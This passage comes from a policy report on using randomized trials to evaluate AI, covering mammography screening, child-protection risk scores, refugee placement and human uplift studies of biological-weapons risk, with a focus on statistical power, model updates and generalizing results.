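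The AI passed narrowly. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If both groups had had the same number of these cancers, the confidence interval would have reached roughly 1.35 and the AI would have failed. A system exactly as good as two radiologists had only slightly more than a one-in-five chance of passing. The researchers had planned for at least 80% power, but with so few interval cancers, they could realistically reach that only if AI reduced these cancers by about a fifth. A regulator that wants to approve systems that are merely as good as current practice would have to accept a wider margin or require a much larger trial.

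Choosing the margin is a value judgment. For every 100,000 women screened, MASAI's margin meant accepting up to 35 more interval cancers in return for about 92,000 fewer readings. Lång and colleagues say they weighed workload against interval cancers when they chose the margin. Where radiologists are so scarce that women wait months for screening, the trade may be worthwhile. A vendor would prefer a wide margin, so the regulator should set it after asking the people who get screened.

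### Looking early without being fooled

In a long trial, people may suffer while researchers wait for the final result, so it makes sense to check the data along the way. But each additional check increases the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real effect.

Suppose a tool has no effect, and researchers look five times, after equal batches of patients. At each look they declare an effect if the p-value is below 5%. If the five looks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. They are not independent, because each look includes all the earlier data. If X₁, X₂ and so on are the standardized results of the batches, the test at look *k* uses

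Z*ₖ* = (X₁ + … + X*ₖ*) / √*k*

The correlation between the results at look *j* and a later look *k* is √(*j*/*k*), which is 0.71 for the first two looks. Because the second look partly repeats the first, it adds 3.3 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm instead of 5. By the fifth look, the total chance is about 14%.

| Look | Chance of a false alarm so far, testing at 5% each time | p-value needed under the O'Brien–Fleming rule |
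|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 4.1% |

The last column shows a common remedy. Researchers require very strong evidence to stop at the first looks and less at later ones, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%. Another rule uses the same threshold, about 1.6%, at all five looks, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the end. A spending rule generalizes both. Researchers fix in advance how much of the 5% they can have used by the time they have, say, 40% of the data. They can then add or move a look, provided that the results so far didn't influence the timing.

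In the hypothetical sepsis trial, 160 patients in the alert group and 200 in the control group have died by the halfway point, which gives a p-value of 2.7%. If this is the only early look at the data, the O'Brien–Fleming rule allows stopping only when the p-value is below about 0.5%, so the trial continues. The rule also helps prevent exaggerated results, because a trial that stops when the measured benefit is unusually large tends to overstate the true benefit.

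Researchers can stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than they need to stop it for benefit, because wrongly abandoning a new tool leaves patients with the care they had before. A check that can stop a trial only for harm, like the safety check in MASAI, also can't raise the chance of wrongly declaring a benefit.

An independent committee called a monitoring board applies these rules. It usually consists of clinicians and at least one statistician, who review the results by group and recommend whether to continue the trial. The researchers don't see these results, because someone who knows that the AI is doing better may treat later patients differently. Lång and colleagues mention no such board in their report on the safety check. The principal investigator, Kristina Lång, knew the early results and also read mammograms in her clinical work. The other radiologists learned the results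 only after enrollment ended. One informed reader out of 16 probably made little difference, but a board would have avoided the problem.

### When every site gets the system in turn

A stepped-wedge design combines the trial with the rollout. All hospitals begin without the system and switch to it group by group, in random order. Managers may accept this more readily than a trial in which half the sites go without the system.

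A staged rollout has a weakness: more hospitals use the system as time passes, so anything else that changes over time can look like an effect of the system. Suppose four groups of hospitals adopt, one after another, a sepsis alert that does nothing, while better antibiotics reduce deaths everywhere. Deaths will be lower in the periods when more hospitals have the alert, so the alert can appear to save lives.

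| Quarter | Death rate in every hospital | Groups without the alert | Groups with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.5% | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9.0% | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8.5% | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 0 | 4 |

If the groups are the same size, the average death rate is 9.5% without the alert and 8.5% with it. The alert seems to prevent one death per 100 patients, but within any single quarter, death rates are the same with and without it. Analysts therefore have to adjust for calendar time, which works only if the trend in death rates is similar in every hospital.

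Model updates make this worse. If the vendor replaces the model at the start of quarter 4, only one group is left as a comparison for the new version, and by quarter 5 there is none. The usual analysis assumes the system has one constant effect, so it would combine the two versions into a single estimate that is accurate for neither. Hospitals can avoid this by freezing the model during the trial, or by keeping a few randomly chosen sites on the old practice after the last step. A stepped-wedge trial used as a deployment gate also needs a rule for canceling the remaining steps, because otherwise every site gets the system regardless of the early results.

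### When the model changes

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, about a year before the trial's result on interval cancers came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 117,709 past examinations from Norway.

The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, although 23 of the 200 rose to the top score and 24 dropped out of it. It also gave the top score to 31% of the women whom radiologists had recalled needlessly, up from 25%.

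Under MASAI's rules, a second radiologist reads any mammogram that gets the AI's top score, so updating the AI changes which women get a second reader. Version 2.1 appears to perform better on past images, but the improvement is in cancers that radiologists already find without AI. The update could still help a radiologist reading alone who would otherwise have missed one of these cancers. Tests on past images can't show whether it does, because no radiologist saw the scores when reading them.

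The FDA handles updates through predetermined change control plans. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can list the changes it expects to make, the tests each must pass and the risks involved. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes may need one. In Fosset and colleagues' example, the plan for a sepsis model allows recalibration but not a change of architecture. A similar plan would not cover Transpara 2.1, because its developer changed the architecture.

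These plans save regulators from reviewing every small fix, but they can rest entirely on accuracy tests. A deployment gate should ask whether an update could change what people do:

- **A security fix that leaves the output the same:** The developer reruns stored cases to confirm that nothing has changed.
- **Recalibration for a changing patient population:** The hospital also runs the new version silently for long enough to see a useful number of bad outcomes.
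- **A change in whom the system flags or what staff see:** Researchers randomly compare the new version with the one that passed the trial.
- **A new use or a very different group of patients:** The system starts again at the silent stage.

Each updated version should be compared with the version that passed the trial, not with the most recent one. If each version could be up to 20% worse than the one before, three updates could raise the rate of interval cancers by 73%, even though each passed its test.

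A platform trial could make such comparisons routine. It has one standing protocol, and versions join and leave as separate arms, so researchers don't have to set up a new trial each time. But time trends can distort the comparison. Suppose version 2 joins in July, when the death rate has fallen from 10% to 8% regardless of treatment. Even if version 2 had no effect, it would seem to cut deaths by one percentage point when compared with control patients from the whole year, who average 9%. A fair comparison uses only control patients who entered the trial from July on.

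Platform trials suit common outcomes that appear quickly. MASAI needed over 50,000 women per arm and two years of follow-up, and few screening programs could run a trial that large and long for every new version.

### Results that arrive too late

Fosset and colleagues consider traditional randomized trials a poor fit for AI, largely because the model may be out of date by the time the results appear. MASAI seems to support their point, since it began enrolling women in April 2021 and reported its primary outcome in January 2026.

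But much of what MASAI tested applies to versions other than 1.7, because the trial tested whether one radiologist who knows a mammogram's risk score can safely replace two who don't. Lång and colleagues expect differences between algorithms to matter less than differences between radiologists. They are also storing the trial's images so researchers can run new versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. If a later version does at least as well on those images, it's reasonable to expect a similar result in practice.

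Much of the delay also came from waiting for interval cancers to appear, which no trial design could have sped up. The team knew within 17 months that detection had not fallen. A regulator could allow limited expansion based on an early result like this and withhold full approval until the slower outcome is known.

Fosset and colleagues also argue that a trial would face "catastrophic confounding" if the definition of the disease changed during the trial, as the definition of sepsis did in 2016. This is a real danger in a stepped-wedge trial, but not in a trial with two parallel groups, because the new definition applies to both groups from the same day. The change would make a parallel-group trial's result harder to interpret without favoring either group.

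The objection is much stronger for language models, because developers can replace them within months and their advice can change in many ways at once. Penda's trial tested a tool built on GPT-4o, and a clinic that installs a similar tool today would probably use a different model. The trial's evidence on how clinicians respond to alerts may still apply, though.

### Whether clinicians lose their skills

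A trial can show that doctors do better with AI but miss a decline in how well they work without it. The best-known evidence of such a decline comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight them. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centers introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards.

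If the tool caused that drop, the loss is serious, because doctors may have to work without the tool when software fails or when they change hospitals. But the study compares two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to a period or, in the later one, to colonoscopy without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The result is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but it is not enough to conclude that AI erodes skill.

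MASAI could not provide that test, because the same radiologists read for both groups. If they had come to depend on the AI, their readings in the control group would have been worse, and the AI would have looked better than it was. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones gives rough detection rates for the last 26,000 women. With AI, the rate was about 7.2 per 1,000, up from 6.1 in the interim results. Without it, the rate was about 4.6, down from 5.1. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the AI and trusting it more. Loss of skill could explain the fall in the control group, but so could chance, since the number of cancers is small.

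Researchers could test for lost skill with Wang and Baiocchi's design, which takes the tool away from randomly chosen staff. Mammography programs have a particular reason to do this, because radiologists with 44% fewer images to read get less practice unless the program cuts its staff to match. The MASAI team let only radiologists with more than two years' experience read alone. If AI takes over part of the routine reading, the next generation may need longer to gain equivalent experience.

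### What reviews of medical AI trials have found

Few trials of medical AI are as large or as careful as MASAI. Several 2026 reviews of medical AI trials reach similar conclusions, though the reviews overlap.

| Review | Trials | Reported success | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues | 31 randomized trials in heart and circulatory care | 71% | 23% at low risk of bias |
| Ceccarelli and colleagues | 54 randomized trials across health care | 74% | From 20 participants to 288,832 clinical interactions |
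| Zah and colleagues | 84 trials of digital health tools, not all randomized | Not pooled | 61% calculated the sample size they needed |

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials with nearly 1.7 million patients in total. More than 1.5 million were in one British trial of AI stethoscopes, which found no significant effect on new diagnoses of heart failure. Most of the successes in the review were in steps in care, such as how quickly staff took an image, rather than in survival or heart attacks. About two-thirds of the trials followed patients for less than a year. Ong and colleagues also pooled trials of AI that reads heart images or recordings and found 26% fewer major events such as heart attacks (interval 4% to 42% fewer), but they rate the certainty of the evidence in the review as low or very low.

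Only one of the 54 trials in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) favored the control group. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical setting, so hardly any result had been replicated. Zah, Grbic and colleagues (2026) found in *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* that only 21% of the trials measured safety and that 7% reported no statistical analysis.

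A success rate above 70% in trials of medical AI should make a regulator suspicious, since most drugs don't get past Phase 3. AI may succeed more often, particularly at narrow tasks such as spotting growths in a video. But researchers can also raise the success rate by measuring something easy to improve, and journals tend to prefer positive results. Regulators could remove much of this bias by requiring researchers, as a condition of deployment, to register every trial in advance, name a primary outcome that matters to patients and publish whatever they find.

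Poor reporting makes a trial's results harder to use. CONSORT-AI, a checklist published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reports of randomized trials. They include the version of the algorithm, how staff dealt with poor-quality input, how people used the output, and what errors the system made. Ong and colleagues found only moderate adherence. Zah and colleagues summarize an earlier review of 86 trials, of which only 19% reported using the checklist. A regulator could require trials to follow the checklist before accepting them as evidence, since a hospital can't tell whether it is buying the product that was tested unless it knows which version was in the trial.

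## Judging whether results hold for other groups and places: child protection and refugee placement

An agency that installs the exact version of a system tested in a trial may still get a different result, because its staff, caseload and the help it can offer differ. Even at the trial site, an average benefit can hide harm to a small group. Two trials in American child protection and one in Swiss refugee placement show how far a regulator can generalize from a single result.

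### A risk score in Colorado

In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to review new reports of child abuse and neglect. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial that randomized whether the teams could see a risk score. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the analysis covers 4,681 children.

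The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1 and 48% at a score of 20. The model relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation. The teams did not have to look at the score or follow it. They recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The trial randomized mothers rather than reports, so a child who was reported again normally stayed in the same group.

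Grimon and Mills needed a measure of harm that the agency did not control. Removals and investigations are the agency's own decisions, so a score can change them without making any child safer. They therefore linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, visits related to drugs or alcohol, injuries from assault or self-harm, and visits where a doctor recorded maltreatment. They converted each count to standard deviations from the control group's average, then averaged the six into a "harm index." Each kind has equal weight, so one rare visit for recorded maltreatment moves the index more than one common emergency visit.

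With the score, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), and injury visits fell 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. Total hospital visits did not fall significantly, so there is no clear sign that families were avoiding hospitals.

The result is fragile, though. The worst-affected child had an index 29 standard deviations above the mean. In a group of about 2,340 children, one such child raises the average by 0.012 standard deviations, a quarter of the effect.

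### Why 29% became 21%

A year earlier, a previous version of *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) had reported 29% fewer injuries from the same trial. The main change between the versions was which children Grimon and Mills counted.

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children in the hospital analysis | 3,431, from the trial's first year | All 4,681 |
| Kinds of visit in the harm index | 5 | 6, adding drugs and alcohol |
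| Change in the harm index | −0.061 | −0.050 |
| Change in injuries | −29% | −21% |
| Rough 95% interval for injuries | 51% fewer to 6% fewer | 43% fewer to 2% more |

The researchers had sensible reasons for leaving out the later children. Their hospital records covered only a few months, and the county gave every team the score once the trial ended. But the researchers had not registered this restriction in advance, so in 2026 they went back to the full sample.

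Short follow-up can't fully explain the smaller figure, because it lowers the number of injuries in both groups and should leave the percentage difference about the same. Subtracting the first-year figures from the full ones suggests no reduction among the last 1,250 children. That may be chance, or the benefit may have faded, as it did with Travis County's bail score.

Grimon and Mills also corrected two other errors. A software command had wrongly made the narrowing of disparities between groups of children appear highly statistically significant. An earlier draft had suggested that the score made teams relatively less likely to investigate high-scoring children, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers removed 544 children whose teams had never opened the tool.

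If approval for deployment had depended on injuries as the primary outcome, with the usual 5% significance threshold, the score would have passed in 2025 and failed in 2026 without a new trial. A regulator should therefore make researchers register the sample and the follow-up period as well as the outcome. It should also have a second team repeat the analysis from the raw data before it decides. Grimon and Mills disclosed their corrections, but a vendor would have less reason to look for such errors.

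### Different decisions in Northampton County

When the Colorado teams had the score, they chose different families to investigate, but not more families overall or more with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate had somewhat less harm recorded by hospitals afterward.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. When they had the score, the teams mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes, which fits this account. But the differences were small, the researchers chose which words to count, and they can't rule out that the teams would have taken the same care with any number on the screen.

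A risk score seems to have worked in a more obvious way in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial there with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months.

| | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny |
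| Effect on decisions | Same number of investigations, but of different children | More foster care and services for children at highest predicted risk, little change for others |
| Main sign of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

The two trials' results are in the same direction, which is encouraging, but neither trial replicates the other. A county might need more foster homes if it copied Northampton's tool, but would not if it copied the Colorado tool.

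The Northampton benefit is also harder to interpret. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents, so fewer people may have reason to report them. Later reports could fall partly because of the extra placements, whether or not those placements were good for the children. Reports are also a noisy measure. In Colorado, repeat reports from the police fell by 12.5% with the score while those from schools and other educators rose by 7.6%, and neither change was significant. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that it stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse. A regulator should ask for hospital data like Colorado's before approving the Northampton score.

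### What 170 children can show

Many critics fear that such scores will lead agencies to investigate Black families even more often. In the Colorado control group, teams investigated reports about Black children roughly 20 percentage points more often than reports about other children. With the score, the rate for Black children was 13 points lower. But only 170 of the 4,681 children, under 4%, were recorded as Black, and race was missing for 29%.

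The width of a confidence interval depends on the number of people in the group. If *n* children in each arm of the trial face about a 50% chance of investigation, the 95% interval for the difference between the arms extends in each direction by

1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*)

| Group in the Colorado trial | Approximate children per arm | Interval around the difference |
|---|---|---|
| All children | 2,340 | ±3 points |
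| Hispanic children | 400 | ±7 points |
| Black children | 85 | ±15 points |
| Smallest group of Black children by score level | 23 | ±29 points |

For Black children as a whole, the interval runs from about 28 points fewer investigations to 2 points more. The true interval is wider because siblings usually share one decision, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated children.

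The most striking result concerns Black children with below-average risk scores. Without the tool, teams investigated them at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children, and with it the gap nearly disappeared. This finding would be important if it held up, but some of the groups compared had only a couple of dozen children, and estimates from such small groups are often far too large. The data provide even less evidence about whether investigating fewer of these children left any of them in danger, because serious harm is much rarer than an investigation.

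Enrolling more white children would hardly help, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of Black children investigated, a trial would need about 770 Black children, before allowing for siblings. If 3.6% of the children enrolled were Black, as in Colorado, the trial would have to enroll over 21,000 children. In a county where 30% of reported children are Black, about 2,600 would be enough. A regulator that cares about this question should choose a county where a large share of reported children are Black.

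Baron and colleagues likewise found no evidence that the Northampton score widened racial disparities. But if the confidence interval includes a five-point increase in the racial gap in foster care placements, a regulator can't treat the result as proof of fairness.

A smaller gap is not always an improvement, either. An agency could close a gap in investigations by investigating more white families for no good reason. Researchers should report what happened to each group as well as the difference between groups.

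### Too many subgroups

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. Each extra test for a difference between groups makes a false finding more likely, as with multiple outcomes in the bail trials.

Deciding whether a tool works differently for two groups requires comparing its effects directly. A common mistake is to conclude that it works for one group but not the other because only one result is significant. Suppose a tool prevents 8 injuries per 1,000 girls, with an interval from 0.2 to 15.8, and 4 per 1,000 boys, with an interval from 3.8 more injuries to 11.8 fewer. Only the result for girls is significant. But the difference between the effects is 4 per 1,000, with an interval from 7 in the boys' favor to 15 in the girls', so the data give no good reason to think the effects differ.

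Grimon and Mills did test such differences directly. They examined whether the score helped more in complicated cases, which they defined in three ways:

| Sign of a complicated case | Extra reduction in the harm index | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Notes expressed uncertainty | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Discussion lasted at least 15 minutes | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Child had a recent hospital visit linked to maltreatment | 0.31 | 0.01 |

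The simplest correction for running several tests is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With three tests the threshold is 1.7%, and only the result for a recent hospital visit meets it. The three results agree with one another and with the proposed mechanism, so the idea deserves a test in the next trial. But they are not yet enough reason for a county to restrict the score to complicated cases.

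Applying this correction to possible harms would be a mistake. If a regulator demanded stronger evidence of harm for every extra group tested, a vendor could hide harm to a minority by adding more groups. A better rule would be to name a few groups in advance, set a limit on harm for each, and require the confidence interval to exclude anything worse. A tool will often fail that test for small groups because there is too little data. The regulator could then combine results from several sites, or approve the tool only with close monitoring of those groups.

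### Matching refugees to Swiss cantons

Switzerland distributes asylum seekers among its 26 cantons by quota, mostly without regard to where they might find work. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, tested a program called GeoMatch that takes employment into account. It uses a few facts, such as age, nationality and native language, to predict how much of the next three years a refugee would spend employed in each canton. It then recommends the placement that should raise total employment within the quotas.

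From January 2020 to June 2023, the trial randomly gave placement officers either GeoMatch's recommendation or a canton drawn at random from the places available. The analysis covers the first 2,000 cases with complete records, where a case is a single refugee or a family. Both kinds of recommendation looked the same on screen, and neither officers nor refugees knew where a recommendation came from. Such blinding is impossible when the control group gets no advice, as in the bail and child-protection trials. Officers followed about 97% of the recommendations in both groups, so the trial tested the quality of the matches but revealed little about how officers handle advice they doubt.

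The two groups had separate but identical sets of places, divided by canton and nationality. This prevented spillover from one group taking the other's places. It also meant that GeoMatch could not succeed by sending everyone to the cantons with the most jobs.

Choosing who goes where can still raise expected employment when the same canton is better for everyone. In a made-up case, refugee A has a 30% chance of finding work in canton X and 15% in canton Y, while refugee B has 28% in X and 25% in Y. Each canton has only one place. Sending B to X and A to Y gives an expected 0.43 jobs, and swapping them gives 0.55.

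| Outcome | Control group | Effect of GeoMatch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first three years in work, all cases | 22.3% | +2.2 points | 0.05 to 4.3 |
| Same, people placed in 2022–23 | 22.3% | +3.9 points | 1.1 to 6.7 |
| Any adult in work after three years, all cases | 47.7% | +5.2 points | 1.1 to 9.2 |

The primary result is only just distinguishable from zero. It amounts to less than one extra month of work per adult over three years, but that is a good return on a program that costs little to run. The quotas probably reduced the effect, because they prevented GeoMatch from placing more people from one country where others from that country already lived, or more French speakers in French-speaking cantons. GeoMatch also had only half of the slots to work with, a limit that would disappear in full use. But the quotas did not stop refugees in the two groups from competing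 for the same jobs, so some of the gain may have come at the control group's expense.

For people placed in 2020 and 2021, the effect was close to zero. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, since the model had been trained on data from an economy with open restaurants and hotels. In those years, refugees were no more likely to be employed in cantons the model ranked near the top for them than in cantons it ranked in the middle, though later they were. The researchers retrained the model about every three months, but it predicted three-year outcomes, so it couldn't learn about the pandemic economy in time.

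This explanation is convincing, but the comparison between years was not in the registered plan. The plan did warn that the pandemic might weaken the predictions. The team registered it in March 2023, well after the pandemic began but before receiving any employment data. Several of the researchers also developed GeoMatch. A regulator should base its decision on the 2.2 points and treat the 3.9 as a reasonable hope for normal times.

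### When a result can travel

The Swiss result shows that a model can stop working at the same agency within months. Moving a tool to another agency changes even more. The simplest adjustment is for a different mix of cases:

Effect at the new site = sum over groups of (group's share at the new site × effect in that group)

In Colorado, 52% of children had case notes expressing uncertainty. The score lowered the harm index by 0.096 for these children and had no measurable effect for the others, which averages to a reduction of 0.05 across all children. If only 25% of cases in another county had such notes, the expected reduction would be 0.024, about half of Colorado's.

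The formula assumes that the effect in each group would be the same in both places. It can't estimate effects for people who were missing from the trial. For example, the Colorado analysis excluded calls about foster families, and emergencies that needed an immediate response had no score.

The assumption can fail even between similar agencies. Douglas County, also in Colorado, ran a randomized trial of a score from the same developer and on the same scale. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of team discussions about 207 reports. Teams had access to the score in some of the discussions. Workers accepted scores that matched their own judgment and explained away those that didn't. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number." The researchers found only two decisions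 that changed because of the score.

One possible reason is timing. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score only after they had discussed the case and made a first assessment, so they already had an opinion to defend. In the other county, someone read out the score before the team deliberated. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference, but a trial could easily randomize when teams see the score. Some Douglas workers also admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. Grimon and Mills note that disruption from COVID-19 and the way the Douglas trial assigned access left it with too little statistical power to show whether children benefited, so a weak response from staff doesn't prove that the score failed there.

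Whether results hold elsewhere also depends on local rules. In Allegheny County, where Rittenhouse and colleagues found a narrower racial gap, the highest scores lead to an investigation by default. The Colorado trial is poor evidence for such a rule because its teams had full discretion. Grimon and Mills estimate that forcing teams to investigate more high-scoring children would have added little, since teams that had the score were already finding most of those in danger.

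Before relying on another site's trial, an agency should compare at least these features:

| Feature | Why a difference matters | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload | The model may rank local people poorly, or the trial may have included too few people from some groups | A silent trial, with results for each group |
| Current practice | Advice adds little where staff already do what it recommends | Compare past decisions with the scores |
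| Staff and routine | Staff may see the score too late, distrust it or have no discretion | Observe a short pilot |
| Services | Finding a child in danger helps only if someone can act | Count investigators, foster homes and programs |
| Outcome records | Local data may miss the harm that the trial measured | Check a sample of records |

If all of these are close and the software is the same version, a county could adopt the tool without a new trial, preferably withholding the score from a small random group for a year. Colorado and Northampton provide some evidence for such a step, but not much for taking it in a city with many Black families, overloaded investigators and a rule that makes high scores binding.

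When only the routine differs, a small trial that measures staff decisions may be enough if earlier trials have shown that the same change in decisions helps people. A county that wanted Colorado's benefit would have to show that its teams investigate more of the children who turn out to be injured, because agreeing with the score more often would not be sufficient evidence.

A full local trial is necessary when different people make the decision, when a voluntary score becomes mandatory, when important services are missing, or when the original trial included very few people from a large local group. It is also necessary when the original control group's procedure was very different from local practice. GeoMatch, for example, was compared with random placement, so its result does not apply to a country where officers already match refugees to jobs by hand.

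When some reports lack a score by accident, comparing them with scored reports can provide evidence more easily than a randomized trial. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large US county where a technical constraint affected which reports had a score. The comparison is fair only if the gap is unrelated to how serious a report is.

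Trials in several places at once would show how much the effect varies. Suppose trials in many counties find that a score reduces injuries by 20% on average, and that the true effects follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, only about one new county in 44 would see no benefit or an increase in injuries. If it is 20 points, about one in six would. A regulator can't learn which of these is closer to the truth from a trial in one county, however many children it enrolls.

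## Where trials reach their limits: general-purpose models and rare catastrophes

A child-protection score has one use, and a trial can test how well it works in a particular county. But people use the same general-purpose model, whether as a chatbot or as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to write software, ask about a rash and study for an exam. A good result in one of these uses is weak evidence about the others.

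Testing every use separately would be impractical. If a regulator listed 50 important uses and each trial needed 3,000 people, the trials would need 150,000 people. At the usual 5% threshold, a model with no effect on anything would still seem to have an effect in two or three of the trials. No single outcome covers all the uses either, because it makes no sense to average a few minutes saved for each of a million programmers with one attack that succeeds because of the model's help. Developers also update their models often, and people in the control group can open a rival chatbot on their phones.

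### Human uplift studies

Researchers use human uplift studies to measure how much access to a general-purpose AI model changes what people can do. Many test whether a model would help an amateur do serious harm. Most are small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic found no significant uplift in a 2024 trial with 30 experts and no evidence of any in a 2025 laboratory trial with eight people. Trials of that size could detect only very large effects.

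For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who had run human uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. The practitioners proposed remedies for most of the problems they described, but each remedy is only partial.

| Problem | Proposed remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the model during the study, sometimes without notice | Keep one fixed version available throughout | The public may have moved on to a newer version |
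| People in the control group use AI anyway | Block it on study computers, and let people admit to cheating afterwards without penalty | Blocking is hard outside a laboratory |
| People differ in their skill with AI | Train everyone first, or randomize within skill levels | Users may become more skilled after the study |
| The study covers only one route to a harm | Build shared libraries of test tasks | An attacker may take a route that nobody tested |
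| Participants know whether they have AI | Hide the groups from the people who score the work | Expectations can still change how hard people try |

Some practitioners would also drop the data of people who admit to cheating. That could hide some of the uplift if the weakest members of the control group are the most likely to cheat, so the main analysis should use intention to treat.

One practitioner complained that people often confuse how well users can work with an AI model today with how well they would use it after several years of practice. A regulator deciding on a release needs to know how well people would use the model after that practice, but a study measures only how well they use it now.

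Researchers must also decide what the group without the model can use instead. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a study in which ten novices used the company's new model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. They planned, on paper only, how to make a biological weapon. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the outcome had been simple success or failure, and two of the ten people using Kimi K3 had succeeded, eight of the ten using Beam would have had to succeed for a significant difference.

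Comparing a new model with a rival is a sensible way to estimate how much risk one release adds, because an attacker could use the rival anyway. But as with updates to medical AI, small changes can add up over several releases, which one practitioner called a "boiling frog" problem. Researchers therefore also need a fixed baseline, such as a group with no AI.

Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) turned many of these lessons into 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They ask researchers to keep the model version fixed, track whether people use the AI they were assigned, name one primary outcome in advance and report harms such as lost skills. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines makes studies better.

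They also recommend a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would require about 70% more participants for the same statistical power. The stricter threshold is sensible when a company claims a benefit, but a regulator should not apply it to studies of dangerous uplift, because it would make a real danger easier to dismiss.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

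*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest uplift trial in a biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for eight weeks on tasks related to making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

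Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of three tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

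People with AI did get further. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of people with AI than of people without it. After seeing how few people had finished, the team designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The results suggest that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, though they may have helped somewhat.

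*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tests as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. A regulator who relied only on these tests would have expected far more uplift in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

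### What the result means for newer models

The result applies to the models that participants used, which changed during the trial. Participants received a new OpenAI model on August 7 and a new Anthropic model on August 18, four days before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn that their findings may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

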